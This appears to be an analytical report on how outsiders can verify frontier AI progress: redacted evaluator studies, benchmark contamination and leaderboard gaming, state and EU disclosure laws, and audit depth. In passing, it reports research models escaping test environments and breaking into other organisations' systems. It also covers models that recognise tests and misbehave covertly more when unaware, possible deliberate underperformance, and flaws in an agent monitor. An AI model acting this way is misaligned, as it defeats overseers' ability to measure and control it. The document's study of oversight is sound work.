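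Three weeks before METR published its study, Anthropic accepted tighter limits on redactions under a newer agreement. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October the company gave six METR employees broader access and agreed that they could publish assessments without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture. McCandlish described that arrangement as separate from the earlier study. But if Anthropic can accept those limits there, a general fear of helping rivals does not sufficiently justify redactions as broad as those in November.

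The redactions left METR's overall conclusion visible, although it was awkward for Anthropic. It contradicted the impression the company had given in August, and it came out shortly before the share sale and less than two months after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. A report of rapid progress may also have pleased investors, so the decision to let METR publish doesn't establish Anthropic's motives. It is still evidence against the suspicion that the company used its redaction right to conceal the acceleration itself. The redactions mainly kept outsiders from checking the causes and judging how long the faster pace might last.

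McCandlish said that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons of the redactions, and promised a report "in the coming weeks" analyzing how fast Anthropic is progressing and where it stands relative to the threshold. Outsiders can compare that report with METR's only if Anthropic states which earlier period it counts as having the fastest sustained rate, gives index scores for Models 2, 3 and 4, and explains whether it would consider the threshold crossed when a doubling is plausible or only when it is the best estimate.

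## A shared test suite: published or hidden questions

If every developer's models were given the same tests under the same conditions, developers could no longer leave unfavorable results off their launch pages. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index already works somewhat like this for released models, because Artificial Analysis chooses the tests, runs them itself and publishes the scores.

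Version 5 of the index came out on 28 October 2026. About 60% of it now uses private questions or held-out answers, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fell much further behind the leaders. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, concludes that the gap widened because developers had inflated their scores by optimising for public questions and couldn't do the same for hidden ones. The scores on the individual tests give this explanation only limited support. If it is correct, any shared suite should hide its questions.

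### Nine tests in four categories

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives each category a quarter of the total.

| Category | Test | Weight | Hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long business projects | 15% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA, office workflows | 5% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf, long professional documents | 5% | No |
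| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line work | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, research workflows | 15% | No |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard physics problems | 10% | Answers |
| General | AA-Omniscience, factual recall | 15% | Yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond, academic questions | 10% | No |

The hidden share had been 40% in version 4.2 and 45% in version 4.3, both from September, according to Artificial Analysis. To guard against copying, the company also gives a FrontierCode attempt a score of zero if a scanner detects the model looking up the solution.

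### Why open-weight models fell back

On version 4.3, the strongest open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader, according to IT之家. On version 5 the gap was 12 points, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best models that people could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32. Artificial Analysis had given GLM-5.3 44 points on version 4.3, so its score fell by 12 when the tests changed.

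The widest gaps that IT之家 reports are on public tests. If contamination were the main reason open-weight models trail, they should do worst on the hidden ones. K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up selection from Humanity's Last Exam, which has been public since early 2025, so a model that had memorised public questions should have done well on it. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10% and accounts for 3 of the 12 points between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5.

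Open-weight models held up better on FrontierCode, which is hidden. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and K3.1 Pro 25.5%, about level with Google's new Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. (The test has only 132 tasks, so differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance.)

One result, however, is consistent with contamination. K3.1 Pro scored 67% on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0, higher than every other model, but did poorly on Terminal-Bench-Science, a newer test with the same format and harness. Moonshot may have trained the model on material similar to Terminal-Bench, or the model may be weaker at science.

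Harder tasks can widen the gap between two models' scores without any contamination. The CritPt subset leaves out 30 of 70 physics problems because seven frontier models solved them in every attempt. Suppose two models both solve those 30, and one solves 24 of the remaining 40 while the other solves 14. On all 70 problems they score 77% and 63%, a gap of 14 points. On the hard subset, the same answers score 60% and 35%, a gap of 25 points.

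The best evidence that version 5 widens the differences between scores comes from running one model at several levels of reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores spanned 20 points on version 4.3 and 29 on version 5, while GPT-6.1 Sol's span doubled from 10 points to 20. A model has the same training data at every effort level, so contamination is unlikely to have widened these spans. K3.1 Pro trailed the leader by 3 points on version 4.3 and 12 on version 5. Doubling would account for a gap of only 6 points, leaving the other half unexplained. This estimate is rough, because extra effort may help most on the long tasks that version 5 favours.

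Artificial Analysis also changed the mix of tests, raising coding and science from 20% to 25% each and dropping its version of OpenAI's public GDPval test. Some of the weighting is a matter of convention. AA-Briefcase produces a chess-style rating, from which Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 before dividing by 2,000. A lead of 400 rating points therefore adds 3 points to the index, but would add 6 if Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge the AA-Briefcase answers. Artificial Analysis spreads the work among them to limit favouritism towards a judge's own family, but this protects the three companies from one another's bias better than it protects other developers.

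Open-weight models also trailed on hard tests before these changes. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the top three scored 34% to 36% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5. Harder tasks and a changed mix probably explain much of the fall. Contamination may have added to it, but we can't tell how much from the published scores.

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

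Artificial Analysis could isolate contamination by comparing public and hidden questions from the same test. AA-Omniscience is a good candidate, because Artificial Analysis published 600 of the 6,000 questions in its first version. The calculation for an open-weight and a proprietary model would be

extra gain = (open public − open hidden) − (proprietary public − proprietary hidden)

Suppose the open-weight model scores 45% on the public questions and 38% on the hidden ones, while the proprietary model scores 55% and 54%. The open-weight model does 7 points better on the public questions and the proprietary model 1 point better, so the extra gain is 6 points. If the 600 questions were a random selection, differences in difficulty and subject matter would affect both sets alike and cancel out. With one pair of models, chance would typically shift the result by about 3 points, so the comparison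 would need several pairs. It would also miss any contamination that helped both models equally.

Artificial Analysis could measure the effect of the changed mix by replacing one test at a time for a fixed group of models, then applying the old weights to the new tests. It probably has most of the necessary results, because it introduced many of the changes in steps between June and October. It could check the effect of difficulty by comparing the models only on new tasks that older models solved about as often as they solved the old tasks. If the gap shrank to its former size, harder tasks would be the likely cause of the increase.

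### What kept 60 benchmarks useful

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and concluded that expert curation helped a benchmark resist saturation, while hiding the test data did not. This finding seems to undermine the case for hidden questions.

They drew most of the benchmarks from 61 reports that developers published between 2022 and 2025, and added others to cover more languages and formats. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, authorship and known faults. For each one, the team took the top five scores from a public leaderboard and calculated

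R = (best score − fifth-best score) / expected noise

S = exp(−R²)

If S is close to 1, the test can't distinguish the leading models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the best and fifth-best scores were 99.2% and 98.2%. The expected noise was 3.4 points, so R was 0.30 and S was 0.92, which the researchers class as very high saturation.

The noise figure depends on a debatable choice. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, so that a few enormous tests would not dominate, which meant treating MATH-500 as if it had about 22 questions. With all 500, the noise would be 0.7 points and S would be 0.14, which is low saturation. They report that only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same class when they use the full number, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changes. Their headline result, that 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, is therefore much less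 secure than their comparisons between benchmarks. Their finding that larger tests resist saturation is also partly built into the formula, which gives larger tests a lower noise figure.

The finding about hidden data is based on only four private benchmarks. If two were saturated, the true saturation rate among private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Hiding questions could therefore help a lot without the study detecting it.

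The evidence for expert curation is also tentative. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, but crowdsourced ones tended to be older, and Akhtar and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effect of curation from that of age. Their examples of durable benchmarks include the ARC-AGI series, but Astra nearly completed the third version in September with the Provider Adapter.

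Even if both findings are right, they don't conflict with the case for hidden questions. Akhtar and colleagues measured whether the best models' scores have bunched together, not whether those scores are inflated. Suppose five models score about 80% on a public test, and then one developer trains on the questions and scores 95%. The scores are now more spread out, so S falls and the benchmark looks better. Hidden questions can prevent that inflation without stopping good models from bunching at the top. Most of Version 5's hidden tests are also new, difficult and written with experts, so it can't show whether hiding the questions matters more than those other features.

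### Checking the questions or trusting their keeper

When a test's questions are public, outsiders can rerun it and look for faults, as they did with the SWE-bench tests, but developers can train on the questions.

Hidden questions make this harder, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs the test to write sound questions, grade them correctly and treat every developer alike. Only Epoch AI and the people it gave access to could find the faulty problems in FrontierMath.

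Testing a model can also expose hidden questions to its developer. To test a proprietary model, the keeper of the questions normally sends each one to the developer's servers, where the developer could record it. An open-weight model can run on the keeper's own computers. Developers of proprietary models are therefore the first companies able to see a private test, and a contract against keeping the questions helps only if they obey it. There is no evidence that any developer has collected Artificial Analysis's questions this way.

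Developers would have more reason to train for a test suite if all of them were measured on it. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that the field knows much more clearly how to raise scores than how to create meaningful tests. A developer that knows which nine tests will decide its ranking has a strong incentive to train for the skills they measure, even if it never sees the questions. This is a good reason to renew a common suite often and keep other tests alongside it.

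### FrontierMath and its owner

FrontierMath shows how a benchmark's keeper can lose trust even if nobody cheats. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming its sponsor, OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper the same day.

In *Clarifying the creation and use of the FrontierMath benchmark* (January 2025), Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the problems and their solutions apart from a holdout set of 50. Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing the arrangement until around o3's launch, so some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was funding the work. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that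 Epoch should have been more open.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and measured about 10%. The lower score does not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the released model differed from the one announced in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power, a better harness or a different selection of problems in its own test. But readers who saw the 25% in December had no way of knowing that OpenAI also owned the test.

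Epoch has since disclosed what OpenAI can see, and it withheld 20 of the Tier 4 problems from the company. In January 2026 Epoch reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of those 20 and only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. If OpenAI had trained on the visible problems, the model should have done better on them, so OpenAI can use this result as a stronger defence than its verbal promise.

### The best of 27 variants

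Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, avoids the problem of leaked questions because its users keep writing new ones. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few developers could privately test many variants of a model on a leaderboard and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor on the same leaderboard, but anyone can check the paper's statistical argument.

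Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and each score is off by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ. If Φ(x) is the chance that one score is less than x standard deviations above the true level, the chance that all 27 are is Φ(x)²⁷. This equals one half when

Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/27) = 0.975

which gives x = 1.95. That is the median for the best score, and the average is slightly higher, at 2.0. So the developer can expect to publish a score about two standard deviations above the model's true level, without having improved anything. The first few tries bring most of the advantage, since the average is already 1.2 with five variants and 1.5 with ten.

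The size of the effect in rating points depends on the number of votes. With 3,000 votes per variant against equally strong opponents, σ is about 6 points, so the best of 27 variants would be rated roughly 13 points too high. With 1,000 votes, it would be rated 22 points too high. Fresh votes after the release would remove this inflation, because the winner's luck would not repeat.

Fresh votes don't help when the developer releases a different model from the one it tested. Meta advertised the Arena score of an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick, which had ranked second. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, tested it. That difference is too large to be luck. Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, which probably suited the voters' tastes.

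Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the Arena, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Developers can use this data to train models that the site's voters prefer, so frequent private testing can improve a developer's leaderboard results through training as well as luck.

After the Maverick episode, LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its policy the way LMArena expected. It published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head contests and said it was updating its rules. LMArena also disputed much of *The Leaderboard Illusion* and kept testing unreleased models under code names. Private testing helps developers find weaknesses before a launch, but hiding how many variants they tried distorts the leaderboard.

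Artificial Analysis faces a similar risk because it sometimes has a model's score ready on launch day. It could reduce that risk by stating how many unreleased variants each developer submitted.

### Designs between open and closed

A suite does not have to be entirely public or entirely private.

| Design | What outsiders gain | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published method and sample questions | A way to check prompts and grading | The samples may be better than the rest |
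| Published questions, hidden answers | A way to spot unclear questions | Developers can work out the answers |
| Release of retired questions | An audit of past scores | Faults come to light late |
| Fixed versions | A fair comparison over time | The test saturates |
| Results from every developer | Less selective reporting | Unreleased models stay out |
| Human times and running costs | A sense of what a score means in practice | Timing people is slow and expensive |

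Artificial Analysis already uses several of these. It publishes its prompts and scoring rules, and its *AI Model Evaluations* links to sample sets for AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience. Samples are most useful if the keeper picks them at random, because a hand-picked sample could leave out faulty questions. If a fifth of a test's questions were faulty, a random sample of 30 would almost certainly include at least one faulty question, and if one in twenty were faulty, the chance would still be 79%.

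Releasing retired questions would allow a fuller check. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, it dropped saturated questions as well as the 600 public ones. It would lose little by publishing the saturated ones, because they no longer separate the best models. A keeper could prove that it had not quietly repaired the questions before release by publishing a digital fingerprint of the whole test on the day it starts using it. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Outsiders could compare it with the released questions without having seen them in advance.

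Keeping a test version fixed is harder when its questions are hidden, because they need regular replacement. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 in June, and three more major revisions followed by the end of October. A single chart of GLM-5.3's scores across these versions would suggest that the model got worse, although it had not changed. A test's maintainer can link two versions by running the same older models on both. Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Progress Index, which places models released since November 2022 on one scale. It is partly modelled on Epoch AI's index and is no better than that index at measuring how far apart models are.

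The cost of running a model can matter as much as its score. On version 5, Opus 5.5 gains 23 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, while the cost per task rises from $0.98 to $10.04. At the lowest setting it scores about 35, one point below the figure IT之家 gives for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. A developer can give very different impressions of the same model by reporting only its highest score or only its lowest cost.

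Measuring how long people take on the tasks would let readers convert scores into something like METR's time horizon, but it would add considerably to the cost. If two people each spent four hours on every one of FrontierCode's 132 tasks, that would take 1,056 hours and cost about $53,000 at METR's minimum rate. The keeper would have to pay again for each new set of tasks.

The most practical suite would combine hidden current questions with a random public sample, dated fingerprints and the release of each retired set. Until a set is retired, a second organisation that takes no money from developers could inspect its hidden questions. The reported results would have to cover every model tested, including variants that developers decided not to release. This would make it much harder for developers to choose favourable tests or hide unlucky runs. But the suite could cover internal models,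 such as Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4, only if developers submitted them.

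## Legal duties to disclose and auditors inside the companies

A shared test suite would miss much of the best evidence about progress, such as the interviews and staffing figures that METR used at Anthropic, even if developers submitted their internal models to it. A law can require developers to disclose such evidence, and auditors can go into a company and examine it directly.

In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026), Thorsten Holz argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. A victim may notice a break-in without the developer's help,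 but can't see what the model was trying to do or how often it had tried before.

### Questions about internal models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that developers should answer about the models they use internally for sensitive work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems that run their models. The questions apply even if customers can also use the model, because the risk comes from the work it does inside the company.

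| Subject | What a developer would disclose | Benefit | Cost | Way to reduce the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores, lead over public models, share of internal computing | Shows the pace of progress | Reveals strategy and may spur rivals to race | Delay publication or give rounded figures |
| Usage | Tasks, time spent working unsteered, share of training changes that experts review | Shows how serious an accident could be | Reveals workflows and invites criticism | Publish a summary and give details to a trusted third party |
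| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, stress tests, results of misalignment tests | Lets experts find weaknesses | May help attackers get round safeguards | Redact, or share through secure channels |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, how staff report problems | Shows whether the company manages risk properly | May embarrass the company or discourage it from looking hard | Keep outside reviews confidential |

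The share of computing is especially useful because it can't saturate. If unreleased models went from 20% to 60% of a company's internal use in three months, outsiders would learn that staff strongly preferred them, whatever the benchmarks showed. But rivals would learn it too, and Charnock and colleagues accept that such figures may have to go only to regulators or evaluators under a confidentiality agreement.

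The suggested test scores are less promising. Charnock and colleagues give RE-Bench and the faulty SWE-bench Pro as examples, but warn that both may be close to saturation.

They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's use of internal models changes significantly. They prefer a separate report to a chapter in the system card, which appears only when a model is released. Anthropic's Model 2 finished training in July, so under this rule the public would have heard of it by about the end of October. Instead, the public learned of it from METR's study in November.

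The paper picks out four questions for developers who find the full list too burdensome: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how the models' capabilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training pipeline human experts review. Outsiders would learn much about progress only from the answer about capabilities, which need only be broad.

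A developer could also understate what its models can do, and readers of the report could not check. Developers probably have more than a weak incentive to mislead when a high figure would trigger expensive safeguards, as it would under Anthropic's policy on accelerated research, though Charnock and colleagues think the incentive is weak.

### California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

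California's SB 53 already requires developers to report on internal models, but mostly to the state. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and a report on each new model when they deploy it.

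The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, but giving an outside evaluator access doesn't count. A model used only by employees and outside evaluators therefore needs no public report. Instead, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

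According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments to the bill removed assessments of internal models from public disclosure and made the summaries confidential. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for any company the main duties cover.

New York then repealed the 2025 version of its RAISE Act and replaced it, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The new version requires the same frameworks and public reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, says the quarterly summaries go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

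Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it is the first of the three state laws to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to verification. But neither the audits nor the framework that auditors will check starts until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

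The European Union regulates general-purpose models through its AI Act and a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. The code asks for a report on each model that describes how the developer uses it, including in building other models. Charnock and colleagues note that the code doesn't specify what the developer must disclose about internal use or what it must make public.

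| Law | Internal models | Who receives the information | What the public sees | Required test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Covered by the framework and regular summaries | Office of Emergency Services | The framework and reports on released models | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Covered in the same way | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The same as in California | None |
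| Illinois SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Covered by the framework and regular summaries | The state and an auditor | The framework, reports on released models and some information about audits | No common test, but a yearly audit |
| EU AI Act and code | Partly covered, with an unclear exemption for research | EU AI Office | No specific rule for internal use | State-of-the-art evaluations, but no common test |

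California lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. New York permits redactions on the same grounds. "Trade secrets" could cover much of what Anthropic removed from METR's study. Illinois has rules for publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and those rules will determine how much outsiders learn from its audits.

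None of these laws would reliably have prevented the gaps in Anthropic's August report. They deal with catastrophic risk, and a developer can make much faster progress than the public realises without having identified such a risk. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, so a prosecutor would probably have had a weak case.

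California's duty to report incidents is also narrow. A developer must report a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and any harm that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, but only if the model does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, only the rule on deception could plausibly have applied. So even the state might not have been told of an incident like those Holz describes.

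### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found three recurring gaps across the European rules, the California law, the original RAISE Act and a proposed federal law.

The laws are unclear about which internal uses of a model they cover. California requires a developer's framework to cover decisions to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but doesn't define "extensively". The EU AI Act exempts research before a model goes on the market, but its definition of putting a system into service includes the developer's "own use". A company that uses an unreleased model to write most of its code could describe that use as either research or operation. The code of practice narrows this gap by asking developers to assess risks throughout a model's life.

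The rules are also written as if a model stays much the same between reports. A developer can keep training an internal model, or connect it to new tools, without releasing a new version. In Europe, the developer must reassess the model after a significant change, but it decides which changes are significant. Neither California's law nor New York's original law defined which changes required a new report before the next one was due.

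Regulators still know less than the companies do, because they receive summaries instead of the underlying results and can't independently find out which internal models exist. The federal proposal would let officials request code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper compare this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where drug companies must submit trial plans and results before a drug goes on sale.

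Illinois has since addressed part of this last gap, because an auditor will be able to check a developer's account against its records. The effect may reach beyond Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three similar state laws to work as a national standard, since the large developers operate nationwide.

A yearly audit is much less useful for tracking models that change between reports. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will be able to handle tasks almost 80% longer after three months and about ten times as long by the next audit. The Illinois law was also written to check whether developers comply with their own frameworks, so an auditor could confirm compliance without ever reporting how capable a company's newest model was.

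### How deep an audit goes

The word "audit" can describe anything from reading a company's report to spending months with its staff. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, which the researchers consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second level, which the researchers recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole.

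At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. According to the paper, nobody can yet do an audit at either of the top two levels. An auditor would need to know, for example, that the company had not hidden a better model. The audits that are possible now can therefore make concealment harder, but they can't rule it out.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a related scale with three levels of access for evaluators. With black-box access, evaluators see only the model's answers and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets evaluators examine all the model's internal activity and retrain it. Each level also comes with more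 information about how the developer built and tested the model.

The paper matches these levels to the EU code, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a sudden jump in capability might justify white-box access. Evaluators also need enough time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little chance to rerun a test that goes wrong.

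Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests are becoming less reliable because models can recognise when someone is testing them. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited o3's written reasoning. When the researchers removed passages in which the model considered whether it was in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could see only the model's answers could not have run this experiment.

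Written reasoning may not reveal everything either. Apollo cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, which found signs that the model suspected a test in 6.5% of cases in its internal activity, but in 0.8% in what it wrote. These results concern behaviour, so they don't show that models hide their capabilities. But a model that recognises a test could also deliberately do badly on it, making its score too low. Apollo does this kind of testing and would benefit from deeper access, though the experiment with o3 supports its argument.

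### From pledges to desks in the office

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar pledge within days. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with talks on the details, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

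Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. The October agreement gives six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Reuters also describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, is in the lowest.

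So the public can trust some chapters of the same risk report more than others. An outside analysis, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, argued in September that Anthropic's judgement about chemical and biological risk relied largely on subjective evidence and needed independent verification. SecureBio could provide something like that verification for the August report, but Anthropic could block the result under the terms of SecureBio's tier.

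OpenAI's clearest example is a pilot that ended before the company made its pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had. They said they expected more openness in future.

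In October, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) also reports that the company had dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Mikita Balesni, one of the two, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them which documents to ask for, so this fear could make an audit worse even if its contract guaranteed full access.

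On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to CNBC, it encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the push for evaluators left open who would pay them, what they would see and whom they would report to. For now, the depth of an audit depends on what each developer agrees to, and a company could honour the accord's wording with a review far shallower than METR's work at Anthropic.

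### Secrets and the people who might leak them

An auditor who learns how a developer trains its models could pass that knowledge to a rival, perhaps without meaning to. An auditor who learns how the developer's safeguards work could help an attacker. An evaluator with deeper, grey-box access to a model may also be able to work out its size and design from the probabilities it produces.

METR's *Updates* discloses that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Companies can reduce the risk from such attacks by keeping sensitive material on their own premises. In OpenAI's pilot, the two researchers worked on company devices that never left the building.

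Some precautions would weaken the audit, however. According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work. METR has asked for private interviews with staff, who are unlikely to criticise a manager while a colleague watches. Another proposal would stop evaluators who work inside one company from working at a second one at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder to compare developers. The fear of leaks is a good reason to control where auditors read documents, but a much weaker reason to control what they conclude.

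### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A harsh report from Faculty could put a much larger commercial relationship at risk.

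METR avoids payment, but it still needs a developer's invitation. Anthropic compared its arrangement with the inspectors that regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Unlike Anthropic, a bank can't ask its regulator to leave. The Illinois law will make audits mandatory, but developers will still hire the auditor.

New York's law requires large developers to pay assessments that cover the costs of the oversight office, according to BillTrack50. A state could use a similar levy to pay auditors and assign them to companies, so that auditors would not lose their income if they displeased one developer. Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

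Finding enough auditors who understand the work and have no ties to the companies would be harder than paying them. METR's study of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at six developers would take about 14 people a year. Even at $500,000 a person, that would cost $7 million, about a tenth of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months. Developers would also have to spare employees to answer questions, and the ones auditors most want to interview are probably the busiest.

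### Trusting a verdict without the evidence

When an auditor publishes a conclusion and the company removes much of the evidence, as happened with METR's study, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the developer. How much this helps depends on how often the auditor would have caught a false claim.

In a made-up example, 80% of developers' claims to be below some danger threshold are true. An auditor who relies mainly on company statements approves 95% of the true claims and half of the false ones. Approval then raises the chance that a claim is true from 80% to 88%. If deeper access lets the auditor reject 90% of the false claims instead of half, approval raises that chance to 97%. The published verdict may be worded the same in both cases, so readers need to know what the auditor could see and which findings rely on company statements.

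An auditor can also assess a company's redactions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and publicly assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. Readers still couldn't see the redacted text, but they no longer had to rely only on the company's explanation for removing it.

This partly answers Holz. Auditors with access to a company's records can discover incidents and verify its account of them, but the public still can't reproduce a result from an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to boards and, in some cases, to regulators, who could question an auditor's reasoning without publishing the evidence. That would be especially useful when an auditor reports that a problem has been solved. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw they found that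 affected its working safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes when they published.
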